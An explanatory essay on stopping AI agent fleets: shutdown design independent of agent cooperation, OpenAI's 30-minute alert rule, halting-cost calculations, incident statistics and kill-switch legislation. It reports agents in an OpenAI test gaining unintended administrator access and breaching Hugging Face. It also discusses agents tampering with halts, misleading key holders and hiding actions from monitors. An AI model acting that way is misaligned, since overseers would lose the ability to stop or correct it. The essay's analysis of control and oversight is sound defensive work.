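Anthropic's constitution, a document published in January 2026 that describes how its Claude models should behave, tells Claude not to undermine people's ability to correct or shut down AI systems, though Claude may object through legitimate channels. It also tells Claude not to help other AIs, including other copies of Claude, behave unsafely, which addresses copies protecting one another.

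These rules specify how a model should behave, but they can't ensure that training has taught it to behave that way. Perez finds real progress in engineering research on systems that resist being stopped, but no robust solution.

### A stop that doesn't need the agent's cooperation

Operators can shut down MuZero, a game-playing system from Google DeepMind, whenever they want. Thornley points out that this is true whatever MuZero "wants", because it doesn't know that anyone could shut it down and has no means of interfering. Agents that browse the web and run code can't be kept unaware of shutdown, but operators can still limit what those agents can change.

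A fleet-wide halt must therefore work without the agent's cooperation and lie outside anything the agent's credentials let it change. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) makes a related case for a small, simple shutdown module, ideally with code that people could verify, that would work even if programmers had made large mistakes in the rest of the system.

To apply the rule, an operator can make two lists. One contains everything the halt relies on, such as the controller, the signing keys, the firewall rules, the inventory of copies and the alerts that wake the staff. The other contains everything the agent can alter, including anything it could reach by creating a new account or releasing new software. Nothing should appear on both. For example, if the invoice agent can edit files on the company's server, the halt shouldn't rely on a lease check in the harness there, because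 the agent could alter it. The halt can rely on the bank to refuse an expired token, since the agent can't change how the bank checks tokens.

The second list has to cover the whole fleet, including sub-agents. Even if most copies only pay invoices, one that maintains the company's servers could disable the halt for all the others. OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to internal systems in July, so an operator should also plan for access that nobody meant to grant. The drawback of keeping agents away from the stop channel is that people or simpler software must then maintain it.

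An agent that can't tamper with the halt controller might still persuade someone who holds a key for ordering a halt that everything is fine. Requiring a quorum of key holders makes this less likely to prevent a halt, provided the others can reach the required number without the person the agent has misled. Key holders should also have evidence that the agent didn't write or select, such as a bank's own records of the agent's payments.

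An agent's cooperation is still useful for reaching a safe state, as when the clinic's agent flags its urgent patients. An operator can ask the agent to cooperate first, but should cut it off at the deadline regardless of what it has reported. If the agent may be hostile, the operator should skip the request, because it would warn the agent that a halt is coming.

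## Who may order a halt, and on what evidence

A halt that works without the agent's cooperation still needs a person or a rule to order it. Someone has to hold the power to stop the fleet, someone has to decide how much evidence is needed, and someone else should be able to review the decision. In June 2026, the US government had the power to cut off Fable 5 but disclosed little of its evidence. That same month, two weeks before their agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI staff had a warning about a test they had the power to stop, and they let it continue.

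### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

On 27 June, a monitoring tool reported suspicious network activity in OpenAI's research systems. According to OpenAI's technical report, responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were exchanging messages through an internal service. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Eight days later, responders found that agents had gained administrator access to that service.

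The rule that OpenAI announced in August reverses the burden of proof by expecting staff to justify continuing an activity after a serious alert. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text. They pass possible problems to slower, more thorough automated investigators, which look for signs such as data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

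Under this rule, staff who are unsure must pause the run, whereas in June they let it continue. OpenAI believes the new monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That seems plausible, but the page would have helped only if staff had then paused the test.

The monitoring is compulsory for training by trial and error and for tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. It covers all tool use by Astra, a newer model with stronger hacking abilities. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing needed for the monitored work.

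OpenAI is building an automatic shutdown for unanswered alerts and plans to set out who may pause an activity, isolate a system or approve its return to service. Its safety governance already includes an internal advisory group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee can review such decisions but is too slow to make them in an emergency.

The 30-minute rule covers OpenAI's own research. For agents that customers run, OpenAI has a separate monitoring system, which can block a conversation automatically only if it can identify which requests belong to that conversation. For some other requests, the system can only alert the customer, and it doesn't cover one widely used way of calling the models. OpenAI could refuse any of these requests, but it doesn't collect the same evidence about all of them.

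### How much evidence is enough

Suppose a halt costs C, an alert has probability q of being genuine, and halting would prevent damage L if it is. Halting is worthwhile on average when

q × L > C

If halting a fleet costs £10 million and would prevent £1 billion of damage in a real emergency, the operator should halt it whenever the chance of one is above 1 per cent. Under that rule, up to 99 halts in 100 could turn out to be unnecessary without the operator having made a mistake. Staff who expect blame for every false alarm will probably wait for much stronger evidence.

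Staff can also investigate before deciding. If the damage grows by r an hour, investigating for T hours is better than halting at once when

q × r × T < (1 − q) × C

The left side is the expected damage during the investigation, and the right side is the expected saving from not halting over a false alarm. Suppose pausing a test costs £100,000 and a genuine problem does £2 million of damage an hour. If the alert has a 5 per cent chance of being genuine, staff can investigate for 57 minutes before the expected damage exceeds the expected saving. At 10 per cent they have 27 minutes, and at 50 per cent they have 3. This assumes that the investigation always reaches the right answer.

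A fixed limit of 30 minutes is therefore too long for alerts that are probably genuine. It is still useful, because people under pressure can't estimate q accurately and the limit prevents them from investigating indefinitely. But it would be far too slow for a large deployed fleet. If an alert took 30 minutes to arrive and staff took another 30 to decide, the million-copy fleet described earlier would take 360 million actions in that hour.

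A large fleet also produces many false alerts. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags one copy in 100,000 each day, and a real fleet-wide fault occurs once a year. A million copies would then produce 3,650 false alerts a year, so a single alert would have only about a 0.03 per cent chance of signalling a fleet-wide fault, far below the 1 per cent threshold. The operator should pause the flagged copy, which causes very little disruption, and look for others like it.

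Several alerts close together are much stronger evidence than one. If false alerts occur independently, three or more will fall in the same ten-minute period about three times a year. An operator who halted the fleet each time would be right about one time in four, assuming that a genuine fault always triggers three alerts that quickly. In this example, halting would be well worthwhile. But false alerts can share a cause, such as a software update that makes thousands of copies do something unfamiliar but harmless, so the operator should check for that before relying on this calculation.

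### Why a company may hesitate

Vermeer told Hall that companies lack the incentive to use a kill switch, even when one is trivial to build, because shutting down a system has competitive and operational costs. Suppose a company pays the full £10 million cost of a halt but would suffer only 5 per cent of the £1 billion in damage, with outsiders suffering the rest. Under the rule above, halting is worthwhile for the company only if the chance of a real emergency is above 20 per cent, whereas the threshold for society as a whole is 1 per cent.

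Companies do sometimes accept large costs. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold. But it did this after a public embarrassment, and pausing training doesn't take a product away from paying customers.

Deciding in advance who may order a halt, and on what evidence, would help. Eran Kahana, a research fellow at Stanford Law School, told Hall that companies without the right policies have "no prayer" of making a kill switch system work. In the main safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, Perez found conditions for delaying a model's development or release, but none for stopping a model that is already running.

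### How often anyone stops a harmful AI system

Perez used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses, to find out how often harmful AI systems get stopped. He had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify 1,400 incidents under rules he fixed beforehand. He settled their disagreements by a set procedure and excluded 187 incidents in which AI was only incidental to the harm.

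Of the remaining 1,213 incidents, 972, or about 80 per cent, involved no stop. The other 241 ended in these ways:

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Decision by a private organisation, such as withdrawing a product | 76 |
| Order from a government or regulator | 58 |
| Court order | 41 |
| Cutoff by a platform or cloud provider | 34 |
| Automatic technical cutoff | 32 |

Perez also asked what could have stopped the other 972. In 340 cases, somebody had a way to stop the system and didn't use it. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but he judged that legal or institutional authority was missing in 506 and technology in 126.

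The pattern was different for systems that act with little supervision. Only 35 of the 632 incidents involved such systems, and technology was missing in 30 of those. Most of the 30 involved vehicles or robots, and only six involved software agents. The study therefore gives little support to the idea that law, rather than engineering, is the main obstacle to halting a fleet of AI agents.

The 80 per cent figure also has limitations. A system that someone stops before it does any harm may never make the news, so it is less likely to be in the database. Perez didn't count a withdrawal as a stop if the harm was already complete, so stops look rarer than they would under a looser definition. He also classified deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps, but acknowledges that others might call many of them technical.

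The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in about 80 per cent of incidents, but they agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only about 60 per cent. Perez rechecked 24 incidents on which the models had agreed, mostly difficult ones, and changed the classification of five. The finding that most reported harms ended without being stopped seems solid, since it also held among the incidents on which the models agreed. The split between incidents where the law was missing and those where the technology was missing is much less certain.

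### The AI Kill Switch Act

A public authority could order a halt that a company has little incentive to make. A bill in the US Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), would give that power to the Secretary of Homeland Security. It sets a $500 million revenue threshold for companies that host models and covers only AI systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing. It exempts personal, academic and non-commercial uses. A developer that only publishes weights for download would probably fall outside the bill, although the Secretary would update the definitions every year and would have to consider how developers release weights.

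Besides keeping the ability to stop their systems, and possibly milder controls such as throttling, companies would have 15 days to report a "covered incident", which means any of the following outside structured testing:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended behaviour by the system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
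- the system hiding its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend.

After consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary may determine that such an incident has occurred and order a proportionate response, up to a complete shutdown. The company must preserve the weights and records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it has carried out the order. The department must then verify this itself, for example by inspecting the site. A company's own confirmation isn't enough, as OpenAI showed when it discovered another checkpoint after announcing a shutdown.

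The evidence needed to order a halt depends on the scenario. Ten deaths is a high threshold, and by the time it is met, a halt may be too late to prevent the worst of the harm. A loss-of-control scenario requires no harm, and its definition, read literally, could cover an agent pursuing a trivial goal that nobody gave it. The main protection against overuse is the requirement that the response be proportionate.

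A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider a halt order, but must obey it in the meantime. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request is treated as refused. The official who gave the order is therefore the first to review it, and a mistaken halt could last a week before the company gets an answer. The company also has 60 days from receiving the order to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review it, but the bill doesn't set a deadline for the court.

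Companies would face fines of up to $2 million a day for ordinary violations and up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. For a company that earns $500 million a year, the larger fine is nearly 15 times its daily revenue. For one that earns $50 billion, it is about 15 per cent of daily revenue, so defying an order might be cheaper than obeying it. The Secretary could also ask the Attorney General to take the company to court. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) points out that the government would still need private companies to cooperate in carrying out a shutdown.

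Lawmakers introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, but the bill might not have applied to that attack. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026) notes that the breach began inside an internal test and involved a model that OpenAI hadn't released. The bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems offered to others. The test arguably stopped being structured once the agents escaped from it, but the exclusion for unreleased models would still apply. The bill might also not have covered the Fable 5 withdrawal, because the government was worried about people misusing the model, not about the model pursuing its own goals.

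In late November 2026 the bill was still with the House Homeland Security Committee. Its sponsor, Ted Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected caucus chair, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. If it doesn't pass by early January, a member will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress.

### Other American proposals

Three broader proposals would give a new regulator in the Commerce Department the power to block dangerous models, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*. They differ in what they would require:

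- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft in early December, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models do to others.
- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.

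Requiring approval before release puts the burden of proof on the company, but it can't catch faults that appear only once millions of people are using the model. The SAFE AI Act would do more to address the reasons companies hesitate to halt a model. Its liability rules would make the developer pay for more of the damage from a late halt, and evaluators inside the company would let the government see evidence without waiting for a report. But most of the Act's measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed one of these bills as well as the Kill Switch Act, it would have to specify what happens when the Commerce and Homeland Security departments disagree about a model.

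None of the three would override stronger state laws. The original FRONTIER Act would have barred states from imposing new obligations on developers in several areas, but Trahan's November outline keeps more protective state laws, Broadband Breakfast reports. Anthropic had circulated its own draft bill, which leaked in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make keeping a dangerous model off the market legally harder than it is now.

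In 2024, California's legislature passed S.B. 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down a model and every derivative they controlled, and to state in advance when they would do so. The governor vetoed it. Current frontier AI laws in California and New York require companies to report serious incidents but, as Perez notes, don't give anyone the power to order a halt. The voluntary commitments that several AI companies signed with President Trump in September 2026 cover controls and audits but don't mention halting a system.

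### Laws in Europe and Asia

The EU's AI Act gives companies control of the stop button for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. The provider must build in the button, and the company using the system must suspend the system if there is reason to think it presents a risk. Regulators can restrict or recall a system, but Perez found that no public authority has the power to press the button.

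A 2026 amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed these duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system, as *The National Law Review* reported in July. Many agents, probably including one that only pays invoices, won't count as high-risk.

The Act's provisions on general-purpose models, on which most agents run, are more relevant to a fleet-wide halt. The European Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall such a model. A provider that refuses faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

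Laws in Asia more often let a government agency order a halt, but on different evidence:

| Law | Who can order a halt, or must make one | When |
|---|---|---|
| Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | Head of any central government agency | To prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies |
| Korea, Framework Act on AI | Minister of Science and ICT | After an investigation finds a breach of safety duties |
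| China, measures on generative AI (2023) | Regulators | If the provider refuses to correct a violation or the case is serious |
| China, measures on human-like AI (2026) | Provider | On discovering a major security threat |
| China, measures on human-like AI (2026) | Regulators | If the provider refuses to make corrections |
| Vietnam, Law on AI | Developer or provider, or a state agency | After a serious incident |

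Korea's older law has the trigger best suited to an emergency, because officials can act before the harm occurs. But Perez doubts that it would work, since it spreads the power across the central government with no body dedicated to using it, and each agency might assume that another was handling the problem. The newer Korean law mentions emergency shutdown only in a provision that funds research into it. China's measures mainly aim to control information, and their powers apply to a service rather than to agents already working in other systems. Perez considers Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, the most complete, because it imposes duties on companies and gives the state a separate power.

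These laws come from his survey of forty AI governance instruments, including laws, technical standards and company policies. He found binding stop requirements in only seven: the five Asian laws in the table, the EU's AI Act and a California law on labelling AI content. Only the EU, Vietnamese and older Korean laws provide a way to stop a system in operation.

Thirteen of the forty are US state laws on companion chatbots, and counting them as one would raise the share with binding requirements from 17.5 to 25 per cent. Perez also left out laws that govern an existing activity, such as vehicle codes. The survey therefore shows that few laws about AI provide for a halt, but it doesn't rule out other ways for governments to order one, such as the one the US government found in June.

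### The dispute over the June directive

The Commerce Department hasn't published the legal basis for its directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), published three days after the directive, concludes that the department was probably relying on export control law. That law lets the department impose a licence requirement immediately by sending a company a letter, as it had previously done to block sales of advanced chips to China. The law can also treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export.

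Rozenshtein found the authority plausible but thought its strength depended on what the government was trying to control:

- The weights fit the law best. But they never leave Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the model, so controlling them would affect only Anthropic's foreign employees.
- Dangerous outputs, such as help with a cyberattack, might count as controlled technology. Whether that justified cutting off all foreign users depended on how well Anthropic's safeguards blocked such outputs.
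- Access to the running model is the hardest to fit within the law, because export controls haven't traditionally covered foreigners' use of online software. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend the controls to remote access.

The legal question therefore depended on the evidence. According to Sacks, the government's case was that the reported bypass gave users the workings of a cyber weapon. Anthropic replied that no safeguard in the industry can resist every narrow bypass, so one such bypass shouldn't be enough to recall a model. The company argued that applying that standard to everyone would essentially stop new releases of leading models.

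Under the expected-cost rule, the government didn't need proof of harm. A small chance of a serious cyberattack could have justified a halt lasting a few days. But under the same rule, a halt is justified only by the damage it would prevent. If people could do the same thing with other public models, as Anthropic said, withdrawing Fable 5 would have prevented very little damage. So the government should have compared Fable 5 with those models before acting, or very soon afterwards.

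Both sides agree that the government should sometimes be able to stop a model. Anthropic said this power should come from "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Rozenshtein argued that Congress should set meaningful standards and a defined process if the government is to switch models on and off. He added that the government reportedly had no plans to apply similar controls to similarly capable models, and that the Pentagon was already in a separate legal fight with Anthropic. Without a published standard, it is hard for the government to show that the directive wasn't a punishment, although these points don't prove that it was.

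Aviation has a process that is both fast and public. In March 2019, within days of the second crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, the US aviation regulator grounded every aircraft of that type under a statute that allowed emergency orders. As Perez recounts, it acted before anyone had established the cause, and only after China and Europe had grounded the plane. The regulator later specified the repairs each aircraft needed before it could fly again. The lack of a final explanation was therefore no reason to delay the directive in June. But the directive would have been easier to defend if it had given Anthropic specific evidence and stated what the company had to do to get its models back.

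Courts can object to a halt order that is too broad. After the Deepwater Horizon oil disaster in 2010, the US government ordered a six-month suspension of deepwater drilling. A court blocked the order, partly because the government had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The government withdrew the order and issued another with the same effect. An order to halt a fleet of AI agents would be easier to defend against this objection if the fault were in the model, because every copy would share it. That defense would fail if the fault were in one customer's harness.

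A court or regulator also needs access to the evidence. In June the most important demonstration came from Amazon, and in July Hugging Face could describe the attack but not identify the model behind it. Perez proposes giving supervising authorities and independent evaluators an enforceable right to see the evidence a halt depends on. He also proposes emergency powers over the infrastructure the agents use and a duty to be able to stop an agent at each point where possible. These powers would have let an independent evaluator compare Fable 5 with other models before Anthropic had to withdraw it, if the government thought it could wait for the comparison.

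### A switch held in another country

Foreign customers lost Fable 5 because of a decision by a government they couldn't vote for or easily challenge, and Gartner called the episode a warning about sovereignty. The AI Kill Switch Act would leave them in much the same position. It requires a company to notify users of an order where practicable, but only the company may petition the Secretary or go to the appeals court. A British hospital could learn that its agents were about to stop but have no right under the Act to contest the order.

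The next order might apply only to foreigners. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need to check users' nationality. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality in June, Americans could have kept their access. The halt would have been less disruptive, but the US government would also have had one less reason for restraint, because its decision would not have affected American customers.

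A country that wants to avoid this dependence can encourage its companies to use downloaded weights, which no foreign government can switch off. But nobody else can switch them off either, including a developer who discovers a dangerous fault. Frequent or poorly explained halts of hosted models could therefore drive users to models that have no stop channel, making future emergencies harder to deal with.

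Alternatively, a government could require providers to run agents on servers inside its borders and give a local authority the power to stop them without waiting for the US government. The provider's home government could still order the provider to stop running them, and a fleet-wide halt might need the agreement of every country where the copies run. Courts already disagree about whether one country's orders to a company should apply worldwide. Perez notes that Canada's Supreme Court upheld an order requiring Google to remove search results worldwide, while the EU's highest court declined to require worldwide removal in another case.
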